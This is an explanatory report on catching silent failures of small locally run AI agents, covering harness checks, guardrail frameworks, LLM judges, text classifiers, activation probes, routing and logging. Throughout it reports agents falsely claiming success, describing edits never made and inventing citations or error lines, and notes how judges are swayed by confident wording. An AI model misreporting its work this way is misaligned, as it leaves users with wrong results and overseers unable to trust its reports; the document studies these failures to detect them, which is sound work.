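| Model size | Value of the completion checks (score) | Tasks with no files, checks on | Tasks with no files, checks off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75B | 0.08 | 7 of 18 | 6 of 18 |
| 1.9B | 0.12 | 0 of 18 | 3 of 18 |
| 3.7B | 0.00 | 1 of 18 | 1 of 18 |
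| 4.7B | 0.00 | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 |

All four ranges include zero. The estimate at around 2 billion parameters is close to the earlier one, though, and one run per task was probably too few to confirm it. The larger models nearly always left files behind, so there was little for the checks to reject. The smallest model often got stuck before it tried to finish. A rule that blocks repeated identical tool calls added 0.41 for that model, which produced files on eight of the 18 tasks only when the rule was on. Checks at the finish help a model that reaches that point with work it can still repair.

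Mingbird's developers wrote both papers, and both score the files instead of counting false claims. In their results, 127 of 357 runs across five harnesses and the same four model sizes left none of the required files, and 85 of those 127 ended normally. Simply checking the working folder after each run would have caught all 85, including four Mingbird runs.

### Six checks for 40 invoices

Before the bookkeeper's job starts, the harness can list the 40 invoice numbers from the file names and save a copy of the spreadsheet. It can then apply six checks:

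| Check | What the harness does | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Tests that each row has a number, a date and an amount | Empty fields, text in the amount column | Wrong values in the right format, missing rows |
| Required steps | Counts one file opened and one row written per invoice | Skipped invoices | Misread amounts, writes that changed nothing |
| Reading back | Reopens the saved file and compares it with the tool calls | Rows that never reached the disk | Amounts that were wrong in the call |
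| Counts and totals | Compares invoice numbers with the list, and the sum with an outside total | Missing, repeated and invented rows, most wrong amounts | Errors that cancel out, wrong dates |
| Version comparison | Compares the older rows with the saved copy | Deleted or altered earlier entries | Errors in the new rows |
| Honest status | Lets the model finish as "partial" or "failed" | False claims about problems the model has noticed | Problems it has not noticed |

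Format checks take the least work and are the easiest to overrate. They have to run in the harness itself. Landgraf, in *Four failure modes you'll hit running a local LLM*, warns that most local servers accept a request for a fixed output format without enforcing it. In his case, a coding error left the format description out of the prompt, and the model made up a different format.

Landgraf, who maintains a program that edits product specifications, also saw why required steps are not enough. A local model called the right update tool and then produced a convincing, detailed description of its changes, but the file had not changed. A test that looked only for the tool call would have passed. His remedy is a tool that returns a hash of the file before and after the call (a short code that changes if the contents do) and a list of the fields that changed, as well as "success". If the model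 reports updating a field but the two hashes match, the harness can reject the claim.

Checking a spreadsheet's total requires an outside source, such as a supplier's statement, because a sum of the spreadsheet's own entries will match them even when they are wrong. If the model enters an invoice for 450 as 540, its total will be 90 higher than the supplier's, which reveals the error. The check misses errors that cancel out, as when the model also enters another invoice 90 too low.

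Comparing the result with an earlier version can catch lost content, which is easy to overlook. Landgraf asked a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model to add a section to a document with five sections. The model returned only the new section, three sentences long, and the editor replaced the whole document with it. A harness could have prevented this by rejecting any result that was missing existing headings. In the spreadsheet, a similar check would confirm that the job left last month's rows unchanged.

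A model also needs to be allowed to stop without succeeding. The four-field report in *Failure-Transparent Agents* allows this, and it nearly eliminated false reports when the error was clearly visible. The harness should still determine the task's status itself where it can. If 37 of the 40 numbers match, the user should see "partial" and the three missing numbers, regardless of the model's closing message.

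When the harness refuses a result, it is safer to name the missing invoices and to accept a new row only after the model has opened the matching file. If the model is told only that it has "37 of 40 rows", it could add three rows with invented amounts and pass the count. The harness should also end the job as partial after two or three refusals, because each retry gives a wrong result another chance to pass. If a wrong result has a 20% chance of passing the checks on each try, independently of earlier tries, the chance that one passes within three tries is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

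If the invoices are scans and there is no outside total, the six checks together still miss an amount that the model misread and then copied unchanged. They also miss a date with the day and month swapped.

Checks can also cause failures. Wang and Huang found in testing that Mingbird blocked every Python script containing the word "format", because a list of dangerous disk commands included that word. Another feature shortened long output to its last 2,500 characters. In one test this cut off three error lines that the model had to report, and in some runs the 2B model made up three plausible ones. Developers should run every new check on a few jobs known to be right before relying on it.

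### What Forge adds

Forge is a free framework that adds checks of this kind, which its developer calls guardrails, to a locally run model. *Forge* (Zambelli, 2026) lists five: prompting the model to retry, enforcing steps, recovering from errors, shortening the context, and setting a memory budget that fits the graphics card.

Forge's documentation describes the main checks. If the model writes a tool call in the wrong format, Forge tries to extract the intended call. If that fails, or if the tool does not exist, Forge sends the model a correction and prompts it again, up to three times by default. The developer can require certain steps before the task ends or before another step, such as opening an invoice before writing its row. Forge also gives the model a special tool for plain messages, because models of around 8 billion parameters often choose wrongly between answering and calling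 a tool.

Many users will install Forge as a proxy, a program that sits between their existing harness and the model server. In that mode it receives one request at a time, so it can't enforce the order of steps. A developer who needs that check can use Forge's own loop or build its guardrails into another harness.

Zambelli tested more than 50 combinations of model and server on nine multi-step tasks, running each task 50 times. An 8-billion-parameter model with Forge had a completion rate of 99%, within a percentage point of large commercial models that also used Forge. Without Forge, the large models' rates ranged from 49% to 87%. The launch post, *Show HN*, gives the small model's rate without Forge as about 53%. AI Beat identifies the small model as Ministral 8B and its closest comparison as Claude Sonnet, which scored 100% with Forge and 87.2% without.

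On a later, harder set of 26 tasks, Forge's documentation reports a rise from single digits to 84% for an 8-billion-parameter model, and from 85% to 98% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The small model is therefore 14 points behind, compared with one point on the earlier set. An earlier version of the documentation gives 86.5% for the best local set-up and 76% on the hardest group of tasks.

The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. Zambelli wrote both the Forge framework and the tests. Without guardrails, every model, even the large ones, scored 0% on recovering from errors. This was probably due more to the bare loop than to the models, and any harness that allowed retries might have done much better.

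The evidence on silent failures is indirect. The guardrails check the form of each tool call and the order of the steps. A model that opens invoice 12, misreads the amount and enters the wrong figure in a valid call passes all of these checks.

### Is the limit the scaffolding or the model?

Zambelli concludes that the gap between local and frontier models comes mainly from the framework around the model, often called scaffolding. He makes an exception for tasks that need a lot of reasoning, where the frontier models did well without help.

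Several results support him, because they change the software and keep the model the same:

- Mistral-Nemo 12B completed 7% of Forge's tasks through one server program and 83% through another, AI Beat reports.
- Landgraf found that gpt-oss-20b used its tools correctly through Ollama but reported work it had not done through LM Studio, another program for running local models.
- The 2B Gemma model scored 0.82 in Mingbird and 0.27 in the best of three other harnesses.

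Wang and Huang gave a 0.75-billion-parameter Qwen model a task in pi, a minimal harness where it had to list folders by typing a command. The command failed, and the model issued it 274 times, until the context window was full. The same model scored 0.79 on the same task in Mingbird, a harness that lists folders through a tool and interrupts repeated calls.

But a larger model can also make up for a plain harness. In pi, the plain harness, the average score rose from 0.17 with the 0.75-billion-parameter model to 0.89 with a 4.7-billion one. In Mingbird, the specialized harness, it rose from 0.66 to 0.97. So the larger model in pi beat the smaller one in Mingbird. Wang and Huang say they can't tell from four model sizes whether the harness matters more or less as models grow, and the studies they review have conflicting results. In one, the most capable model gained most from better scaffolding.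 In another, more capable models gained less on software repairs but more on open-ended programming.

*OpenForgeRL* (2026) trained models inside the harnesses they would later run in. After this training, the models checked their own actions more often and completed more multi-step plans, but they remained weak at recovering from errors.

The strongest evidence that scaffolding alone does not explain silent failures comes from *Blind Spots*. A large model picked out the one correct attempt from the logs, but a 9-billion-parameter model given the same logs and instructions could not, so better retries would not have helped.

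Much of the disagreement comes from counting different failures. Scaffolding is very good at fixing broken tool calls, endless loops and missing files, and Forge's tests contain many of these failures. It can also compensate for the model's weak judgment, but only where a program can check whether the result is right. On other tasks, better scaffolding could increase silent failures, because a run that used to stop with an error now ends with a file that looks finished.

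### What code can decide

A program can check whether 40 files are in the right folders, whether a script passes its tests, or whether a database contains a refund. Rodrigues and colleagues could write 122 checks for their 13 parts because a program could measure every requirement. But no simple program can decide whether a summary of a contract is fair, whether a meal counts as travel or entertainment, or whether a reply to a supplier has the right tone.

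A scoring program can give a perfect score to files with wrong content. In the tests by Wang and Huang, two reviewers read 60 sets of files without seeing the automatic scores. Both reviewers marked the content as wrong in eight of the 34 sets with a perfect score. In one literature overview by the 0.75-billion-parameter model, 22 of the 28 DOIs (permanent identifiers for papers) did not appear in the source material. The overview scored 1.0 because the scoring program did not check the DOIs.

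The researchers found the problem by comparing the DOIs with the supplied list, which is easy to do. Code can often check part of a task in this way even when it can't judge the whole. For a summary, it can check that every amount and quotation appears in the original, but not whether a quotation supports the sentence next to it.

A developer can sometimes change the task so that code can check more of it. For example, a program can read amounts directly from electronic invoices but not from scans. Instead of estimating an average, a model can write a short calculation that the harness can rerun. If code still can't check everything, the closing message should state what the harness tested, for example "40 of 40 invoice numbers present, amounts not checked against the scans".

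## How can the remaining failures be caught in use?

After all six checks pass, the bookkeeper's spreadsheet can still contain an amount that the model misread from a scan. Comparing every row with its scan would take almost as long as typing the rows by hand. As a compromise, a program called a monitor can score each finished job for risk, and a person then reads only the riskiest ones.

A monitor should come after direct checks, not replace them. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), a monitor that looked for unusual behavior raised false alarms on 17 of 101 good runs, while direct checks raised none. With Llama 3.1 8B as the agent, the same checks caught all 110 failures and flagged none of the 10 good runs.

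### Judges that trust confident wording

An LLM judge is a second language model that reads the trajectory and decides whether the task succeeded. Advani tested five judges on customer-service runs by large models, using five versions of the instructions. The best combination of judge and instructions reached an AUROC of 0.64 at telling false successes from real ones, where 0.5 is guessing. Giving the judges the full task specification, which the agent never had, did not help.

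Three of the judges rated runs with confident wording, such as "has been processed", 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete, on a scale from 0 to 1, than runs that admitted a problem. Among failed runs, they usually rated those that falsely claimed success as more complete than those that admitted failure. Removing the agent's closing message before the judge read the run gave the best result.

Judges can also report too many failures. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026), a 24-billion-parameter judge labeled 99% of an 8-billion-parameter agent's runs as failures. Kaynar and colleagues first built a monitor that asked a strong model whether an answer was made up. Of its 118 vetoes, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones, so the team moved most of that decision into code.

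A judge may do better if it sees the result instead of the conversation. *RUIBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate robots, gave a fresh judge only the final camera images from runs that had falsely claimed completion. The judge recognized 70% of the false claims by one agent and 81% by the other. Those percentages don't measure how many good runs the judge would reject, but they suggest showing a judge the spreadsheet and the scans without the agent's account of them.

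### Counting words instead

Advani's better detector was a much simpler program that counts words. It learns from past runs that somebody has already graded, in three steps:

1. It counts the words and two-word phrases in each run.
2. It gives more weight to rare ones. In the simplest version, a word's count is multiplied by ln(N/n), where N is the number of past runs and n is the number that contain the word. If "invoice" appears in all 1,000 runs, its weight is ln(1) = 0. If "unreadable" appears in ten, its weight is ln(100) = 4.6.
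3. It learns a positive or negative coefficient for each word, adds up the weighted counts to get a total z, and converts z into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−z).

Suppose z starts at −3 for an ordinary run, which gives a 5% chance of false success. If "unreadable" has a coefficient of 0.5 and appears once, it adds 2.3, which raises z to −0.7 and the chance to 33%.

This classifier reached an AUROC of 0.85 on tasks outside its training data. A decision-tree version and a small neural network each reached about 0.83. The decision-tree version takes about a millisecond per run on an ordinary processor, compared with about four seconds for a judge.

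Advani reports how many false successes the decision-tree version finds when a person reviews the runs with the highest scores. Per 1,000 claimed completions, the figures work out as follows:

| Runs reviewed | False successes found | Good runs reviewed | False successes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36 | 14 | 35 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 19 |
| 200 | 62 | 138 | 8 |

The middle row comes from a precision of 50% and a recall (the share of all false successes found) of 72%. At that precision, 50 of the 100 flagged runs are false successes. If those 50 are 72% of the total, the total is about 69, and 19 remain among the 900 runs that nobody reads. False claims fall from about 7% to 2% of the claims that reach the user. Reviewing another 100 runs finds only 12 more false successes, or about one for every eight extra reviews.

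This load depends on how often the model makes false claims. In the bookkeeper's batch of 100 jobs, 25 of 80 claims were false, or about 312 per 1,000. At that rate, a monitor that flagged 100 of 1,000 runs would miss about 212 false claims even if every flag were correct. A small model with that record needs better checks or a different job before a monitor is added.

The same arithmetic undermines one of Advani's comparisons. Advani reports that the classifier found four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge for the same amount of review. But the judge's precision and recall imply that about 45% of the runs in its sample were false successes, compared with about 7% in the classifier's. Flagging 10% of the judge's sample could therefore have found at most 22% of its false successes. AUROC is a fairer comparison, and the classifier's is still clearly higher.

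Advani reports a larger gap on AppWorld, with 0.95 for the classifier and 0.54 for the best judge. That test is less relevant because both had to separate false successes from failures the agent reported, which a harness can do by reading the agent's "success" or "fail" in the status field.

### Where word counts stop working

A classifier trained on one kind of work does much worse on another. When Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, the AUROC fell to about 0.69. Adding graded examples from the new domain brought it back up:

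| Examples of each kind from the new domain | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.74 |
| 25 | 0.76 |
| 50 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.83 |

The decision-tree version got worse with the same examples, so the simpler version is better for a new domain. Even so, a bookkeeper whose model makes false claims in 7% of jobs would have to grade about 700 claimed completions to collect 50 false ones. The faults planted in a test plan can produce some of these false claims faster, though they may not resemble natural failures.

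All the runs used to train the classifier came from large models. Small models may word their mistakes differently, and Advani did not test any on the customer-service tasks. The classifier's scores may also partly reflect how the runs were labelled, since a failure counted as a false success only if its closing message contained certain phrases. Removing the 30 most important words and phrases barely changed the result, which somewhat eases this concern.

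An independent test was much less encouraging. In *RECEIPT*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier of the same type on runs by five open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models worked at a command line in a harness that gave commands no input, so commands that asked for confirmation got no answer. Some of these skipped the action and still reported a normal exit. The models falsely claimed success 34 times, and the classifier caught six of these claims when it flagged 10% of runs. Flagging the same number of runs at random would have caught three or four.

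The text of these runs often contained little evidence of failure, so a monitor that reads text had little to detect. Yang and colleagues had much more success changing the harness to show the agent which program was waiting and what input it had requested, which cut false claims from 34 to nine. Seven of the eight harnesses they tested close a command's input when no terminal is attached, so anyone running a command-line agent should check whether their harness does this.

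### Signals from the model itself

People who run a model on their own machine can repeat a job without paying per attempt, read the probability the model gave each token, and record its internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing each token).

Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, compared several of these signals on multi-turn tool tasks, using five models that included Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-9B. For each type of method, the AUROC below is the average of the best method's scores across every model and task set, with the best method chosen separately each time. A user can expect somewhat lower scores, because the best method is known only afterwards.

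| Signal | Extra work per job | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | None | 0.63 |
| Model's verdict on its own run | One more reading of the run | 0.69 |
| Same tools used in repeated runs | Three more runs | 0.71 |
| Same outcome in repeated runs, decided by another model | Three more runs and three judgments | 0.69 |
| Same closing message in repeated runs | Three more runs and six quick comparisons | 0.60 |

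Comparing closing messages worked least well. One good way to compare the tools used in two runs is to divide the number of tools they share by the number of different tools used across both. If one run reads and writes files and another also searches, the agreement is 2/3. This measure can't catch a misread amount, because a run that misreads it uses the same tools as one that reads it correctly. For invoices, a better method is to run the job three times on fresh copies and compare the spreadsheets cell by cell. A person then needs to open only the scans for the cells that differ. Jobs that send emails or pay suppliers can be repeated this way only in a test copy.

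Token probabilities require no extra computation, but how they are combined matters. If 79 of 80 tool calls have a probability of 0.99 and the call that writes invoice 12 has 0.40, the average is 0.98, which looks safe, while the minimum is 0.40. In other cases the average can work better than the minimum. For Qwen3.5-9B on phone-support tasks, the AUROC was 0.73 with the average over all turns, 0.50 with the minimum and 0.23 with the first turn alone. The score of 0.23 means that failed runs usually had higher first-turn probabilities than successful ones.

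Self-assessment was just as uneven. For Qwen3.5-9B, it scored 0.75 on one set of function-calling tasks and 0.36 on airline tasks. Comparing the outcomes of repeated runs scored 0.87 on the same airline tasks, but only 13 of those runs had failed. The confidence an agent states as it works is no more dependable. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) followed four models for up to 50 steps and found that stated confidence did not consistently beat a forecast based only on the step number. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared late. A threshold fitted on five-invoice jobs may therefore be wrong for 40-invoice jobs.

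### Reading the activations

A probe is a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input instead of words. To train one, a developer records the activations at a fixed point in each run, such as the last token before the model acts, and labels each run as a success or a failure. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the developer tries several layers of the model and keeps the one whose activations best predict the outcome on held-out tasks.

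Naagarajan and Streif built a version that needs no labelled failures. It records the average and spread of each activation over successful runs. It then measures how far the activations at each step of a new run are from that average, and uses the largest distance as the run's score. With a Llama-3.1-8B agent on customer-service tasks, its AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.72 for counting the steps.

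Those results overstate how well the method detects silent failures. In many of the test's failures, the agent ended by handing the customer to a person, which is closer to admitting failure than to failing silently. On failed runs in which no tool had returned an error, the AUROC fell to 0.62. For Qwen2.5-7B's confident wrong answers to school maths problems, it was 0.73.

Even a fairly good score produces many false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose the monitor flags 10% of good runs and about 63% of bad ones, which is roughly what Naagarajan and Streif's figures imply. If 50 of 1,000 runs are bad, it flags 32 of them and 95 good ones, so about one alarm in four is real. If only ten are bad, it flags six of them and 99 good ones, so about one alarm in 17 is real. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using the score to decide which runs to review first.

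Probes can also stop a run early. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested them on three small models, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, in a crafting game and a simulated shop. At a setting meant to preserve 90% of successful runs, stopping the runs that the probe predicted would fail saved between 25% and 60% of the generated tokens. A stricter guarantee requires more data. To certify that at least 99% of successful runs are preserved, the probe must be tested on 299 held-out successful runs and let all of them continue.

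### Is the run bad, or the task hard?

A monitor can score well without using any information from the run it is monitoring. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved the first task in nine runs and the second in one. A predictor that always gives the first task a 10% risk of failure and the second a 90% risk has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs. But it gives every run of the same task the same score, so it can't identify which runs of that task failed.

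In comparisons of good and bad runs of the same task, early predictions had an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.55, including predictions from activations. Stopping runs early became worthwhile only when the AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93. The signal was stronger late in a run and for weaker agents, which is mildly encouraging for small models. Ruan and colleagues' probes were not trained on the test tasks, but they could still have learned to recognize difficult kinds of task.

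A monitor that has learned only that scans from this supplier are hard is still useful to the bookkeeper, because it can send those scans to a better model before the job starts. But it can't identify which of two spreadsheets made from the same scans contains the error.

### When every attempt makes the same mistake

Comparing repeated attempts catches errors only if they differ between attempts. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models on 200 questions that required combining facts from several sources. An answer was accepted only when three runs agreed on it, which happened for 54–62% of the questions. Of the accepted answers, 87–88% were correct, 6 to 14 percentage points better than a single run. For the others, about one in eight, all three runs gave the same wrong answer.

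*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment that used disagreement between attempts to detect wrong answers. The AUROC was 0.88 when the wrong answers varied, but 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, when all 15 attempts gave the same wrong answer. These repeated errors were no rarer in larger models.

Taking the most common answer can even lower accuracy. Suppose a model reads a smudged 8 correctly 40% of the time and as a 3 otherwise. The majority of three attempts is right only 35% of the time (0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6). If each attempt were right 80% of the time, voting would raise accuracy to 90%. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested small models on hard science questions and found that majority voting reduced accuracy on 57% of the problems for one model and 66% for another. Agreement between attempts is therefore only weak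 evidence that a result is right, though disagreement is still a good reason to check it.

### Choosing what to pass on

Once a job has a confidence score, the harness can keep the high-scoring results and send the rest to a larger model or a person. To choose the threshold, a developer grades a batch of past jobs, sorts them by score, and plots the error rate among the jobs kept against the share kept. The curve rises if the score is useful and stays flat if it is not.

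Suppose a firm has 1,000 jobs, sorted by the small model's confidence score into five groups of 200, from highest to lowest. The small model gets 2%, 5%, 10%, 18% and 40% of the jobs in the respective groups wrong, and a larger model would get 1%, 2%, 4%, 8% and 20% wrong. Nobody notices a wrong result at first, and each one eventually costs $25 to fix. The larger model costs $1 per job. A person costs $8 per job and makes no errors. The small model runs locally, and its electricity cost is negligible.

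| Share kept on the laptop | Error rate among kept jobs | Total cost, rest to larger model | Total cost, rest to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15.0% | $3,750 | $3,750 |
| 80% | 8.8% | $2,950 | $3,350 |
| 60% | 5.7% | $2,650 | $4,050 |
| 40% | 3.5% | $2,550 | $5,150 |
| 20% | 2.0% | $2,600 | $6,500 |
| 0% | – | $2,750 | $8,000 |

With the larger model available, keeping 40% of the jobs is cheapest. The rule behind this is that a job is worth sending if

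(small model's error rate − larger model's error rate) × cost of an error > fee for sending it

For the middle group, the gain is (10% − 4%) × $25 = $1.50, which is more than the $1 fee. For the second group, the gain is $0.75, which is less than the fee. Only the least confident group is worth sending to a person, because the gain is 40% × $25 = $10, which is more than the $8 cost.

Under the rule, low confidence alone doesn't justify paying for the larger model. If a scan is illegible, for example, both models will fail and the fee is wasted. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026), which studies this kind of routing across languages, also notes that low confidence doesn't always mark errors that the larger model can correct, and that a small model can be confident and wrong.

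Experiments on routing for agents are still small or artificial. *Adaptive Vision-Language Model Routing for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports a test with five text-based tasks and 20 model turns. Turns went to a 139-billion-parameter model when Qwen2.5-7B's confidence, calculated from token probabilities, was below 0.85. This cut the cost by 69%. When the small model also received notes from earlier work, its average confidence rose from 0.83 to 0.96, it handled every turn, and the saving rose to 86%. But higher confidence doesn't mean the answers were better, and a saving on 20 turns is weak evidence about errors.

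A small agent can also hand a job to a larger one partway through. Lei and Huang (2026), in *TACIT-Switch*, trained a policy that detects signs that the small agent is stuck and permanently hands over the rest of the job. It succeeded 7.4 to 11.1 percentage points more often than simpler routing rules at about the same cost, but only in a simulation. In real work, the larger model would receive any wrong rows already in the spreadsheet, so the harness should pass on the original files too.

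### Models that never ask for help

An overconfident model will rarely hand over a task on its own. In *Calibration is the Bottleneck*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) removed a tool that the agent needed and counted how often it declined at any point in the conversation. The rate depended more on the model's family than on its size. Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters declined in 37–47% of cases. Models from the xLAM-2 family, which is specially trained to call tools, declined in under 20% at every size, and Hammer-2.1-7B never declined.

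This is a good reason to have the harness, not the model, decide which jobs to hand off. Even if the model overstates its confidence on every job, the harness can send the fifth with the lowest confidence to someone else, as long as jobs with lower confidence fail more often. When they don't, as when Qwen3.5-9B judged its own attempts at mlflow-register, no threshold will help. Better models may not solve this problem. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* shows that recent frontier models have become better calibrated but have not reliably improved at telling tasks they will solve from tasks they won't.

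Some jobs should go to a person whatever the confidence score. Partnership on AI, a non-profit, recommends closer control when the stakes are high, when an action such as a payment or a deletion can't be undone, or when the agent has wide access to tools. A program can apply rules like these without estimating confidence.

Privacy limits the choices further. Many people run a small model because their invoices, letters or medical notes must not leave the building. Sending the hard cases to an online model, or using one as the judge, breaks that rule. In the worked example, a firm that can't use the larger online model pays at least $3,350 instead of $2,550. Running a larger model overnight on an office machine may be cheaper.

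### Twenty-two failures in one assistant

All the monitors so far look for failures in an agent's run, but many failures in daily use begin in the software around the agent. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) records 22 silent incidents over eight weeks in a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs, such as daily digests and backups. The assistant's main model was Qwen3-235B, with commercial models in reserve, so the incidents don't show how often small models fail. But most of the causes would affect an assistant running on a laptop just as easily.

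| Kind of failure | Incidents | Example | Time unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quirk of the operating system | 1 | A monitoring script crashed on a malformed character | 7 days |
| Wrong assumption in the code | 4 | A program looked for a file in three wrong places, then ran without its filter | 5 days |
| Error hidden or stripped of its cause | 5 | A digest failed with a message that did not mention the used-up quota behind it | 2 days |
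| Error turned into believable content | 4 | A weekly review consisted of leftover headings but was marked as the model's work | Weeks |
| Forgotten step or blocked diagnosis | 8 | Backups failed because the system denied access to the disk | 60 days |

In one incident, a malformed character in a web page caused a request to fail, and a logging mistake saved the error message, "Bad JSON", where the next step expected notes. The model read the message as notes and wrote an industry analysis about a crisis at the company Hugging Face, which the assistant sent to the user as a normal report. The most important repair was to send error messages to a separate channel so that they could no longer reach the model as data.

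People found about 70% of the failures by reading what the assistant sent them. They noticed, for example, that a digest looked shallow or that yesterday's analysis had not arrived. The system's 4,286 automatic tests found almost none, partly because a failure caught by a test never became an incident. Wu then set aside half an hour a week to read the output. A language model that reviewed each day's output also found real problems, including an invented claim, but it had two faults.

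The evidence comes from one system, a personal assistant maintained by one person. Its owner and an AI assistant that helped run it classified the incidents, with no independent check, and the count leaves out failures that nobody has noticed. Still, the system is much closer to home use than a benchmark is.

### What to log, sample and replay

The incidents suggest what a log should contain. For each job, the harness should save:

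- the instruction, the model file and settings, and the full trajectory with raw tool results
- the files as they were before and after the job
- error messages, kept apart from data, with "nothing found" recorded differently from "access denied"
- the closing message, the result of every check, and the monitor's score

When someone finds a failure, the log should also record who noticed it and how long it had gone unnoticed. In Wu's backup incident, the diagnostic tools had themselves been denied access and returned empty output, which the system recorded as normal. That mistake helped the failure last 60 days.

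A job that never ran leaves no log. The harness therefore needs a list of expected jobs, and an alarm should go off when one produces no result. The alarm has to run independently of the harness so that it still works if the harness crashes. The logs will contain the same private documents as the jobs, so they should stay on the same machine and have a deletion date.

A user should read the jobs with the highest risk scores, every high-stakes job, and a random sample of the rest. Only the random sample can reveal failures that the monitor doesn't recognize. In the example with 1,000 claims, 19 of the 900 unflagged runs (2.1%) are false successes. Reading 50 of those 900 runs at random gives a 66% chance of finding at least one false success, and reading 140 gives about a 95% chance. A home user who runs ten jobs a week would need more than three months to collect 140 runs.

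The user should turn every confirmed failure into a test and repeat it after each change to the model, the harness or the server program. Running the test several times with the original settings also shows whether the failure is regular or occasional. Wu reviewed 15 incidents and found that the existing checks would not have fully caught any of them beforehand, but that the checks added afterwards would prevent 13 from recurring.

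The checks and monitors need testing too. Wu discovered that 67 checks had been running empty code for months, passing every time, only when a deliberately planted fault failed to set off an alarm. The bookkeeper can run the same kind of test once a month by changing one amount in a finished spreadsheet and seeing whether a check or a person catches it.
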